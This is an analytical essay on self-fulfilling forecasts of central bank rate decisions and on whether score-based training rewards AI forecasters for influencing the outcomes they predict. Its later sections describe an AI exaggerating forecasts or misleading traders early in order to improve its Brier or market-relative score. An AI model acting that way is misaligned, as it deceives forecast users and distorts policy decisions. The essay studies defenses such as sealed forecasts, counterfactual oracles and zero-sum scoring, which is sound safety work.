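A market can find a self-consistent price even if no trader knows λ. If a contract on a rate rise costs 55 cents and the true chance is 57.5%, traders profit by buying it and have reason to keep buying until the price reaches 60 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a prediction market ends up close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little weight in it, because a trader who can barely move the price tries to estimate the chance of the event, taking it as given.

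The feedback can also be negative. Before the Fed's September 2013 meeting, expectations of tighter policy had already tightened financial conditions, which gave the Fed a reason to wait. With λ at −0.5, the self-consistent forecast is about 53%, closer to even odds than the 55% without feedback. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, recalled that most cases of this kind have at least one correct forecast, though forecasters may not reach it by trial and error. For example, if λ is below −1, each revision overshoots by more than the last.

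### Why a good record cannot reveal the feedback

Suppose traders put the odds of a rise at 60% before each of many meetings, and the committee raises rates at 60% of them, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. These results are consistent with a committee that ignores the odds (λ = 0) and faces data with m = 0.2. They are equally consistent with λ = 0.5 and m = 0.1, or with λ = 0.8 and m = 0.04. Without any influence from the odds, the three committees would have raised rates at 60%, 55% and 52% of meetings respectively.

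A self-consistent forecast is calibrated by definition, whatever odds it gives. Perdomo notes that the outcomes look as if they were drawn from the forecaster's own probabilities, so an observer might conclude that the forecaster is very good and has no influence. The calibration tests that Kalshi's rate forecasts passed therefore can't show whether the forecasts influenced rate decisions, or how strongly.

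For the same reason, high odds don't show that the economic case is overwhelming. In late November 2026, Polymarket's prices implied a 95% chance of a rate rise in December. If the model were right, the data alone would justify a 95% chance if λ were zero, 72.5% if it were 0.5, and 59% if it were 0.8.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical version of the problem. In its hypothetical example, a hospital decides to give radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts early deaths for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they go untreated, even though these tumours respond best to radiotherapy. The patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, and the model still appears to distinguish very well between patients who live longer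 and those who die sooner.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, its use has not changed the outcomes. This suggests comparing the calibration of forecasts that nobody saw with that of forecasts that the committee saw. If λ is 0.5 and rates rise at 55% of meetings when a forecast of 55% is kept private, they will rise at 57.5% of meetings when the same forecast is published. But the Fed meets far too rarely for anyone to detect such a small difference. Futures prices also have no private period to compare, because they are public from the moment trading starts.

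*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) showed that researchers generally can't allow for the economic data by checking whether the odds predict decisions better than the data do. If the forecast follows mechanically from the data, any two meetings with the same data also have the same forecast, so the records can't separate the forecast's effect from the data's.

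They found some exceptions. Random variation in the forecasts would solve the problem, and rounding can too. If the committee saw odds only to the nearest 10 points, it would see an estimate of 54.9% as 50% and one of 55.1% as 60%. The economic data would be almost identical, but with λ at 0.5 the chance of a rise would differ by five points. But the committee sees precise prices, and most large moves in those prices follow news that also matters to the committee.

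### When the odds have room to matter

If the economic data point strongly enough in one direction, the committee's private leaning determines its decision. If m is 1.6 and λ is 0.5, the committee's private leaning towards a rise is at least 0.6, so it raises rates even if traders are certain that it won't. If m is 0.8 instead, any published probability of 70% or more leads to a certain rise. That probability could be wrong by 20 or 30 points without affecting the decision.

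Economic data can clearly support raising interest rates without making it clear by how much. In June 2022, with US inflation at 8.6%, it is hard to imagine any market odds that would have led the Fed to leave rates unchanged. The choice between an increase of half a percentage point and one of three-quarters was much closer, so the odds had more room to influence it.

Under Bonomi and Uppal's formula, with the weight of 0.4 used earlier, traders who are certain of either outcome move the committee's threshold for a rise by roughly 8 basis points. A decision has to be about that close for their forecast to affect the outcome.

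In the committee model, λ is the size of this shift divided by the margin of uncertainty about what the economy needs. If outsiders can estimate the need to within 17 basis points either way, λ is about 0.5. If they can estimate it to within 7 basis points, λ is about 1.2, and more than one forecast could come true. The committee's dislike of surprises therefore has much more effect when outsiders can see that the decision is close. When they know little about what the committee thinks, it usually leans too strongly one way for the odds to change its decision.

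The committee also has time to push back against market expectations before it meets. EconoTimes' *Markets Price a 70.7% Chance of a December Fed Rate Increase* (2026) reports that traders had lowered the odds of a December rise to 70.7% by 31 October, three days after the Fed left rates unchanged. That figure could hardly commit the Fed to anything, because the harm from a surprise depends on what traders expect on the day of the decision, and officials still had weeks to talk the odds up or down.

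Officials can weaken the feedback from earlier odds by pushing back. Suppose the feedback strength λ would be 1.2 if the committee kept silent, but half the time officials make their own leaning clear before the meeting and then act on it. The overall feedback strength falls to 0.6. Forecasts of 0 and 100% are then no longer self-consistent, leaving only 62.5%. Officials are least able to push back during the blackout before a meeting, unless they are willing to brief a newspaper.

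A central bank that gives no hints leaves mistaken market odds uncorrected, but it may still ignore them. In July 2025, traders put the odds of an Australian rate cut at 92%, but the board held rates steady. In the model, the board's leaning against a cut must have been at least 0.84λ. This is easy to satisfy if λ is small, but impossible for an evenly balanced board if λ is much above 1.

So far p has stood for the market's odds or a consensus of forecasts, but a single forecaster usually supplies only part of that consensus. If the forecaster's weight in it is w and nobody else reacts, the forecaster's own feedback strength is wλ. If w is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, increasing the forecast by 10 percentage points makes a rise only half a percentage point more likely.

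Other forecasters may react, however. If they notice that the chance of a rise has gone up and revise their forecasts to match, the consensus moves again. The forecaster's total influence is then

wλ / (1 − (1 − w)λ)

In this example it increases from 0.05 to 0.09. If λ is 0.8, it increases from 0.08 to 0.29. A forecaster with a tenth of the weight could then move its own forecast by ten percentage points and change the chance of a rise by almost three. This calculation assumes that the others know how the committee will respond, which is unlikely. They might also copy a forecaster they trust, which has the same effect as giving that forecaster more weight.

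### Prediction markets and the April 2024 example

In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) sets out when market odds are likely to affect the events they forecast. The basic test is whether the outcome would change if only the odds changed. In the committee model, this is true when λ differs from zero. Nechepurenko adds that the effect matters only if its strength multiplied by the typical variation in the odds exceeds some threshold. With λ at 0.5 and odds that vary by 10 points, the chance of a rise would vary by five points.

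According to Nechepurenko, market odds have the most influence when they are public and easy to understand, when changes in them last, and when people trust the market and are trying to coordinate without knowing what will happen. The odds have less influence when other signals dominate.

Odds of a Fed decision clearly meet some of these conditions. The press reports them daily, and Fed staff present market pricing to the committee. But the Fed's own statements also give traders a strong competing signal. If Nechepurenko is right, Kevin Warsh's retreat from forward guidance may have made market odds more influential, although traders still look for hints from officials.

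The condition about lasting changes also makes sense for rate decisions, because if a jump in the odds disappears within hours, the committee can ignore it without surprising markets. Nechepurenko proposes an index that scores a price move by how long it lasts, how far traders agree on its direction, and how widely the trading is spread among them. After the US presidential debate of June 2024, the price of a contract on a Trump victory jumped by 11 cents on Polymarket, but only 2 cents of the gain remained four hours later. That move scores about 0.15, compared with about 0.68 for a similar jump that lasted after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July.

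These scores are rough. Nechepurenko had no direct figures for how concentrated the trading was, so had to assume a moderate level, and judged the agreement among traders partly from descriptions. The index is a reasonable guess about which price moves could influence people, but the paper doesn't test it by measuring whether donors, journalists or officials responded more to the move with the higher score.

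Nechepurenko regards finance as the strongest case and uses the odds of a Fed rate cut as the main example. On 10 April 2024, new figures showed that US consumer prices had risen by 3.5% over the year to March, slightly more than economists had expected. FedWatch's odds of a June cut fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. Axios' *Odds of a June rate cut fade as March inflation comes in hot* (2024) reported that the odds had been 62% a week earlier, and that the yield on two-year government bonds rose by more than 0.19 percentage points on the morning of the release. The Fed did not cut rates in June.

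Nechepurenko argues that feedback is strongest in finance because traders both read the odds and largely determine the predicted outcomes. That fairly describes bond yields, which traders set by buying and selling. But the FOMC sets the policy rate, so traders can influence that rate only if the committee responds to them. The jump in yields shows that investors reacted to the inflation report or to one another, but it doesn't show whether the lower odds made the committee less willing to cut.

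In the committee model, traders would have published the same odds with or without feedback, so the fall in the odds is not enough to determine how much feedback contributed. If λ was zero, the inflation report alone reduced the chance of a June cut from 50% to 19.4%. If λ was 0.5, the report alone would have reduced it only to about 35%, and feedback caused the rest of the fall.

Nechepurenko acknowledges that the shifts in the odds "did not determine Fed policy" and that the size of the effect "remains an open empirical question". The April 2024 inflation report can't settle that question, because it changed both the odds and the case for a cut.

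## Would training reward an AI forecaster for influencing rate decisions?

A forecast-trained AI is an AI system that developers train by scoring its probability forecasts against what happened. They usually start with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and adjust it to make forecasts that score well more likely. Most use the Brier score, which rewards honesty when the forecast can't affect the event. But if a rate-setting committee responds to published odds, a forecaster could also improve its score by making the committee easier to predict.

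Training can reward an AI forecaster for influencing rate decisions only if someone acts on the same forecasts that the developers score. In most published work so far, nobody could have acted on the forecasts because the events had already happened.

### How developers train AI forecasters

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a probability. Its reward was minus the Brier score. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that another language model had written from sources such as news articles. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and saw each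 only once so that it couldn't memorize the outcomes.

Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A common version, called GRPO, subtracts the average reward for a question from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of those rewards. They found that the division makes models overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model answers 90% once and 100% once. If the event happens, the 100% answer scores better by 0.01, and if it doesn't, the 100% answer scores worse by 0.19. The 90% answer therefore scores better on average. But dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size, so training favors the 100% answer, which scores better nine times out of ten. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within 10 points of 0% or 100%,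 compared with 7.9% without it.

An AI forecaster that drifts towards certainty is therefore not necessarily trying to influence anything. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) also found that rewarding outcomes can harm calibration in practice. Their model estimated the chance that a team would win an American football game, and its forecasts could not have affected the result.

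Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a later project in which the forecasting company Mantic trained a larger open model on about 10,000 questions, after research agents had gathered evidence on each one. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models it was compared with. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model do its own searches during training on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Their model narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 test questions, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). That result is weak, because always answering 50% would have scored 0.250.

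Other developers have moved closer to live events. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used about 800 web sources, some of them on finance, to generate questions due to resolve within three to seven days. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains every day. At 8:00 each evening, its models forecast 500 events due by the next day. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the forecasts and updates the models. It discards the roughly one-third of questions whose answers it can't find by then. Over eight days of training, the forecasts generally became more accurate.

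FutureWorld scores live forecasts and uses them to train models. Han and colleagues do not describe publishing the forecasts or sending them to anyone who could act on them, so the models had no obvious way to influence events.

### How the forecasters compare with market odds

It is hard to say how much any of these models has learned about central banks, because the available breakdowns of question sets don't separate rate decisions from other economic questions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) classed 1,960 of its 11,355 questions (about 17%) from Metaculus (a forecasting website) and Polymarket as "Economics & Business". *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on roughly 1,500 Polymarket questions that resolved after June 2025, and only 14 were about finance.

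ForecastBench, a widely used live benchmark, includes less direct questions about interest rates. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), its questions draw on 165 economic data series. One question is whether the rate on six-month US government debt will have risen by a given date. That rate fell from about 5.25% to 3.5% between 2024 and 2026 as the Fed cut its policy rate, so a model could do fairly well by assuming the rate would keep falling.

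*FedSight AI* (2025) comes closest to a test on rate decisions. In it, several AI agents play members of the FOMC, discuss the data and vote. It reported 93.75% accuracy on recent meetings, equivalent to 15 right out of 16. Kalshi's record on the day of the decision was perfect, but the comparison is loose because the periods may differ and the agents may not have forecast so late.

Markets have usually forecast more accurately than AI systems across questions of all kinds. The best version of Turtel and colleagues' model scored 0.190 on 1,265 Polymarket questions, where lower is better. That beat the 0.202 of OpenAI's o1 but was well behind the market's 0.151. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater came closer, scoring 0.1258 on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, against the market's 0.1106.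 A combination of the system's and the market's forecasts beat the market alone, so the system had some information that prices lacked. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

When a market forecasts better than a model, training rewards the model for copying it. Copying the market exactly would have improved Turtel and colleagues' score by 0.039. Many systems have the chance to do so. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live benchmark in which every model is given the current contract prices alongside the news. ForecastBench gives models the market forecast in one of its two categories, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* FutureWorld's models can look up prediction markets when they search the web, and Han and colleagues say the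 effect on the models' behaviour is still an open question.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, explicitly trained a very small model to copy the market by rewarding it for matching current prices on the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. He argues that outcomes are a noisy training signal, because a forecaster who correctly gives a one-in-six chance of rolling a six looks badly wrong whenever a six comes up. The model's forecasts ended up closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which shows that it learned to agree with traders but doesn't show that it could forecast better than they do.

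A model trained on resolved questions gets no reward for trying to influence a committee, because its answers can't change decisions already made. It can still learn from past decisions that the Fed usually does what traders have priced in, even if it doesn't learn why. If its published forecasts then closely copy the market's odds, readers may mistake them for independent confirmation and become more confident in those odds without any new information.

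### How influence can improve a Brier score

Suppose an AI forecaster publishes a probability r of a rate rise, and the true chance of a rise is then

0.40 + 0.30r

With a feedback strength of 0.3, the true chance of the outcome is 0.40 plus 0.3 times the AI's published forecast. The self-consistent forecast is therefore 0.40/0.70, or 57.1%, with an expected Brier score of 0.245. If the AI publishes 62.5% instead, the true chance rises to 58.75%. The forecast is almost four points too high, yet its expected score improves to 0.244.

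Recall that if the true chance is q, the expected Brier score is

(r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the penalty for misreporting, which rises from zero to 0.0014 when the AI publishes 62.5%. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when q is 50%, and here it falls from 0.2449 to 0.2423. The AI scores better overall because the gain from a more predictable decision is larger than the penalty for misreporting.

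The best-scoring forecast lies further from even odds than the self-consistent one. If s is the self-consistent forecast and b is the AI's own feedback strength, it is

1/2 + (s − 1/2) × (1 − b) / (1 − 2b)

as long as b is below 0.5 and the result lies between 0 and 1. The table keeps the self-consistent forecast at 57.1% and varies the AI's influence.

| AI's own feedback strength | Best-scoring forecast | True chance after publishing it | Improvement in expected score |
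|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57.5% | 57.2% | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 58.0% | 57.2% | 0.00006 |
| 0.3 | 62.5% | 58.8% | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 71.4% | 62.9% | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 78.6% | 0.031 |

A forecaster with little influence gains almost nothing by exaggerating. While its influence is small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. A forecaster with a tenth of the weight in the consensus might have a feedback strength of roughly 0.05, and at that level the exaggeration that scores best is less than half a percentage point. The incentive to forecast certainty becomes strong quite suddenly as feedback strength rises, and above about 0.46 the best-scoring forecast is 100%.

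Exaggeration improves the score more when the odds are already lopsided. If the self-consistent forecast is 90% and the feedback strength is 0.05, the best-scoring forecast is 92.2%, and the improvement is about 30 times as large as in the first row of the table. It is still only 0.0004, about a hundredth of what Turtel and colleagues' model could have gained by copying the market.

If the feedback is negative, the AI does best by publishing a forecast closer to 50% than the self-consistent one. With a feedback strength of −0.3 and a self-consistent forecast of 57.1%, it would publish 55.8%, which raises the true chance to 57.5%.

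### What scoring rules can and cannot fix

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asked whether a different scoring rule would remove this incentive. In his "drift" model, the true chance moves towards the forecast, as in the example above. In his "reversion" model, a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because they think victory is assured. He proved that, in both models, no strictly proper scoring rule makes reporting the true chance the best strategy unless that chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

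Chan also considers audits, which penalize a forecaster for misreporting. Audits reduce the exaggeration but don't eliminate it if the forecaster still earns a proper score. Paying a fixed salary and relying only on audits would eliminate it. But an auditor would have to know roughly what the right forecast was, and Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

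Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the problem extends well beyond Chan's two models. Across a wide range of ways forecasts might affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is completely certain. They also showed that, with a Brier score and two outcomes, the gap between the published and true chances is at most the feedback strength multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example above, this limit is 0.3 × 12.5, or 3.75 percentage points, which equals the error.

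A forecast can be close to the true probability and still do harm. Under the formula in the bank-run example, a forecast of 100% makes the true chance of a run 94.6%, for an expected Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better). A forecast of zero makes the true chance 8.1%, for a score of 0.081. An AI that optimized only its score would therefore predict a run with certainty and make one very likely, because the outcome is slightly easier to predict when a run is likely than when it is unlikely.

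For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues designed scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. But these rules penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than the same errors at others, so a model might learn to forecast well in only part of the range. With three or more outcomes, such as a central bank cutting, raising or holding rates, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast's error as close to zero as desired. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts under the Brier score were often wrong by several percentage points.

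A similar incentive arises when an AI forecasts the effects of a decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance if the policymaker takes one action and a 25% chance if they take the other. If honest forecasts lead to the first action, the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster can bring about the second action by wrongly reporting 40% for both, the expected score improves to 0.21 (lower is better). An AI advising a central bank on inflation could in principle improve its score by steering the bank towards whichever policy had the more predictable results.

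### Would training find the reward?

The calculations so far show which forecast would score best. A model learns to make that forecast only if its training gives it credit for changing the outcome, and some common training methods mostly don't.

FutureWorld's models answer each question four times, and GRPO compares the four answers. In the example with a feedback strength of 0.3, if three answers are 57.1% and the developers publish a fourth of 62.5%, the true chance becomes 58.75%. The fourth answer's expected Brier score is 0.2438, better than the 0.2449 it would have had if all four answers had been 57.1%. But the other three answers are scored on the same, more predictable outcome, and their expected score improves to 0.2426. The exaggerated answer does worse than the rest of its group, so training makes it less likely. Apart from the overconfidence that comes from dividing by the spread,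 this kind of training should settle close to the self-consistent forecast.

The result changes if the model gives one answer per question, the developers publish it, and they compare its reward with what the model normally earns on such questions. The answer of 62.5% then earns more than usual, so training makes it more likely. Developers could also reward influence unintentionally when choosing between versions of a model. If they publish each version's forecasts for a few months and keep the version with the best record, one that exaggerated would get full credit for any effect it had on events.

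Oesterheld and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. Methods that treat outcomes as given and adjust the forecast to fit them lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, whereas methods that search for the forecast with the best total score also reward influencing those outcomes.

The reward would also be hard to detect because individual outcomes are noisy. A developer would need about 120,000 live forecasts of each kind to have an 80% chance of telling 62.5% from 57.1% by their average scores, at the usual 5% significance level. With a feedback strength of 0.05, the number rises to about 400 million. The Fed makes far too few decisions for a model to learn from them alone that exaggerating raises its score.

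A model trained on thousands of live questions a week could learn from other topics that confident forecasts score well when its readers have some control over the outcome, and then apply this to central banks. A capable model might also work this out by reasoning about how its developers score it, without trial and error. Both possibilities are speculative. The published training results include plenty of overconfidence, but no evidence that influence caused it.

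### Do AI forecasts reach rate-setters?

Central banks already use AI, but there is no public evidence that an AI forecast of a rate decision has changed one. Banking Dive reports that all Fed employees have access to an internal AI platform and that people remain accountable for decisions. In his speech *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve*, Waller describes staff using the platform to find the main themes in background material for meetings, but not in FOMC material. Lisa Cook, another governor, has said that the Fed does not use AI to develop or set monetary policy, according to a summary by the website AllMind.

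Elsewhere, AI has moved closer to the economic analysis behind rate decisions. The European Central Bank uses it to help collect, clean and analyse data (Mustacchi, 2026, *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*). *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) introduced tools that let AI agents run statistical models of the economy for central bankers. A machine-learning model at the Czech National Bank forecast quarterly GDP with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026).

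A GDP forecast can affect a rate decision without predicting the decision itself. Such forecasts would create the incentive in the example about inflation advice only if the bank's response to them changed the outcomes used in later training. Quarterly GDP would be a slow and noisy reward because it depends on many things besides the policy rate.

An AI could influence rate decisions more directly through traders, because Fed staff report market pricing to the committee. It could shift the odds that rate-setters see even if they never read its forecasts. Bridgewater's research shows that at least one large investment firm has developed an AI forecaster, but not that the firm trades on its forecasts of the Fed. More than 90% of Japan's financial institutions use generative AI, according to Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* (2026), though that figure covers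 every use, including routine office work. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested language models by having them manage a portfolio of Polymarket contracts, including one on whether the Fed would raise rates in 2025. The benchmark shows that models can be set up to make such bets, but it doesn't measure how much money they control in real markets.

Prediction markets would be easier to move than federal funds futures. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) found that the median value of outstanding contracts in Kalshi's main Fed series was about $279,000 between January 2023 and March 2026. An AI fund with a few hundred thousand dollars could probably have shifted those prices for a while on a quiet day. But other traders would have had a reason to bet against the fund, and much more money is at stake in the futures, so a brief jump on Kalshi might not have affected the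 odds the committee saw.

An AI trader also has a different incentive from an AI rewarded by Brier score, because it makes money by buying contracts for less than they turn out to be worth. If it buys a contract on a rate rise and pushes up the price, any effect on the committee makes the contract more valuable, but each further contract costs more. It therefore gains from influence mainly if it can first build up a position cheaply and then persuade others, for example by publishing a forecast.

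### Many models acting as one

A single AI forecaster is unlikely to have much influence on a rate decision, but many similar ones might. Suppose that ten AI forecasters each supply 5% of the consensus and that the committee's overall feedback strength is 0.5. If all ten overstate the chance of a rise by 10 percentage points, the consensus rises by five points and the true chance by two and a half. If their errors are the same size but independent, they largely cancel, and the true chance typically moves by about 0.8 points. Shared errors would therefore affect the chance of a rise even if no model had an incentive to influence the decision.

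A shared incentive is less likely, because training each forecaster separately would reward it only for its own small effect. In this example, each has a feedback strength of only 0.025. If the self-consistent forecast were 57.1%, each would do best by forecasting 57.3%, while one forecaster with the influence of all ten would do best by forecasting 60.7%. The ten would behave more like that one forecaster if they were copies of a single model whose developer judged it by their combined record.

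Models from different companies seem to make similar forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions from Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and calls the three models, in effect, "a single oracle with noise". Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the squared errors of six models on events after June 2025.

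These correlations exaggerate the similarity, because all the models are scored against the same outcomes. Suppose every event has an 80% chance of happening, and two models each toss their own coin to decide whether to answer 60% or 100%. Their forecasts are independent, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.8, because both are too high whenever an event fails to happen. Comparing the forecasts directly gives better evidence. Mantic did this and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar predictions, so averaging the two added little. Grok 4 and Mantic's own trained model differed more from the others. Training on outcomes doesn't necessarily make forecasters alike, although copying the same market odds would.

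Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' views. He checked whether the Metaculus users' combined forecast moved towards what the models later predicted on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It did, but the shift was no larger than he would expect from people learning more about the events. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to the models, because their combined forecast was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models.

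## How can AI forecasters be trained and tested on policy decisions without that reward?

The simplest way to avoid rewarding an AI forecaster for influence is to score only forecasts that nobody could have acted on. Questions about past rate decisions meet this condition, and most developers already train on them. But Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on historical data might exploit its influence after deployment, when its forecasts can affect the outcome. On past questions, a model that forecasts honestly gives the same answers as one that picks whatever scores best, so a developer can't tell from good training results which of the two it has built.

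### Keeping live forecasts sealed

Developers can also use live questions if they seal the forecasts, recording them before a meeting and showing them to nobody until the committee has announced its decision. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this idea to training a "counterfactual oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. People read most of its answers, and those earn no reward. Occasionally, a random process hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts because what happens when people read an answer has no effect on the reward.

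The drawback is that the published forecasts predict what would have happened if nobody had read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would have made a profit of 10, it learned to forecast 10, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 13. The self-consistent forecast, which would have matched the profit after publication, was 17.5.

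The error would be much smaller for a typical rate decision. Suppose again that the true chance of a rise is 55% if nobody sees the forecast, and 0.40 + 0.30r after an AI publishes a forecast of r. An AI trained on sealed forecasts would publish 55%, which would change the true chance to 56.5%. Its error would be 1.5 percentage points, compared with almost four for the forecast with the best Brier score.

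Sealing removes only the AI's own influence. The committee still sees the market odds, and a good sealed forecast has to allow for the committee's response to them. The seal must also cover every copy of the model. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the first may then be predicting a world in which people read the second's answer. If one copy of a model publishes its forecasts while another is sealed, both will tend to exaggerate together, and the sealed copy's score will benefit from the published copy's influence. Selling forecasts to a hedge fund before the meeting would also break the seal, since the fund's trades could move the odds. This makes sealing expensive for a company that sells early forecasts. Sealing only a random tenth of its Fed forecasts would leave it less than one meeting a year to learn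 from.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which answers are hidden only in the AI's internal model of the world, so nobody has to withhold a real one. The forecasts are then only as good as that model. The paper also notes that people who ask about future risks usually want to make the forecast wrong by acting on it. This is true of a central bank that asks for warnings about inflation, and a score based only on unread answers doesn't penalize a warning that helps the bank prevent it.

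Developers can also use sealed forecasts to test for influence-seeking without waiting for outcomes. They could ask a model for two forecasts of the same meeting, one they will seal and one they will publish. In the example, an honest model would give 55% in the sealed forecast and the self-consistent 57.1% in the published one, while a model that exploited its influence would publish 62.5%. A difference in forecasts is far easier to detect than a difference in average scores. But developers need to know roughly how strongly the committee responds, and the model has to believe what it is told about who will read each forecast.

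Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of safe ones. It works best when publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is right. Suppose the chance of a rise would be 55% without a published answer. The oracle can answer only "rise" or "no rise", and everyone believes it. In the committee model with a feedback strength of 0.5, "rise" would be right 80% of the time and "no rise" 70%, so "rise" is still the better answer. With a feedback strength of 1.2, either answer would come true if the oracle gave it.

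### Scoring against the market or a rival

Another option is to score an AI by how much its forecast improves on the market price. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) explains why honest forecasting normally remains the best strategy under this method. The forecaster can't change the score of an earlier forecast, so subtracting that score doesn't change which new forecast scores best. A model that copies the market gets zero, which makes copying easy to spot, but copying is still the best strategy for a model that knows no more than traders do.

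If the AI can influence the decision, subtracting the market's score does change the incentive. An event that becomes easier to predict improves both scores equally, so that gain cancels out. The AI can still gain by making the market wrong. Suppose the developer records the market's probability, m, before the AI publishes anything. If s is the self-consistent forecast and b is the AI's feedback strength, its best-scoring forecast is

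s + (s − m) × b / (1 − 2b)

as long as b is below 0.5 and the result lies between 0 and 1. With s at 57.1% and b at 0.3, the AI does best by publishing 55% if the market is at 60%, and 57.1% if the market is already there. The ordinary Brier score gives the same result as a comparison with someone who always says 50%. Using the market price instead therefore reduces the exaggeration whenever the market is closer than 50% to the self-consistent forecast.

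This fails if the developer records the price after the forecast has moved it. Suppose the market starts at 50%, the AI honestly publishes 57.1%, and traders move the price halfway towards that forecast. The AI's measured improvement then falls by three-quarters, from 0.0051 to 0.0013. If traders copied the forecast exactly, its measured improvement would be zero, however much they had learned from it.

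An AI could also raise its score by misleading traders. Chen and colleagues note that a forecaster who makes several forecasts may gain by misleading others and then correcting them. If the developer scores only the last forecast before a meeting, the AI could publish a false forecast early on, push the market from 57% down to 47%, and then earn credit for returning it to 57%. If the developer instead scored every forecast against the price immediately before it, the AI would lose points for the false one. The developer would also have to detect informal comments that move traders but don't count as forecasts.

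A rival AI can replace the market in this comparison. Hudson proposes zero-sum scoring, in which each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. With two forecasters who have equal influence on a yes-or-no decision, one's expected lead over the other in Brier score is

(1 − B) × [(rival's distance from s)² − (own distance from s)²]

where B is their combined feedback strength. If B is below 1, each does best by publishing the self-consistent forecast, whatever the other does. With B at 0.3, publishing 62.5% against an honest rival would cost 0.002. If B is above 1, the sign reverses and both gain by moving as far from s as they can. Zero-sum scoring therefore fails when the committee follows forecasts so closely that more than one could come true.

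### Asking about the reaction function

Developers could ask the AI what the committee would do if inflation were 3.4% and unemployment 4.1%, instead of asking for the odds of a decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* requires the stated conditions to block every path by which the forecast could affect the outcome, so the question isn't safe merely because the AI can't change the inflation figures.

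The paper illustrates this with Covid-19. If a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents one, no single forecast can be right. Separate forecasts of the chance of an outbreak with and without distancing can both be right, because the forecasts affect the outbreak only through the decision to impose distancing.

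Inflation and unemployment don't pass this test for rate decisions, because a published forecast can still affect the committee by moving the market odds. The developer could add the odds to the conditions. In the committee model with a feedback strength of 0.5 and data that lean slightly towards a rise, the AI would report a 30% chance of a rise if traders were certain of no change, 55% if the odds were even, and 80% if traders were certain of a rise. These answers would show how far the committee accommodates the market.

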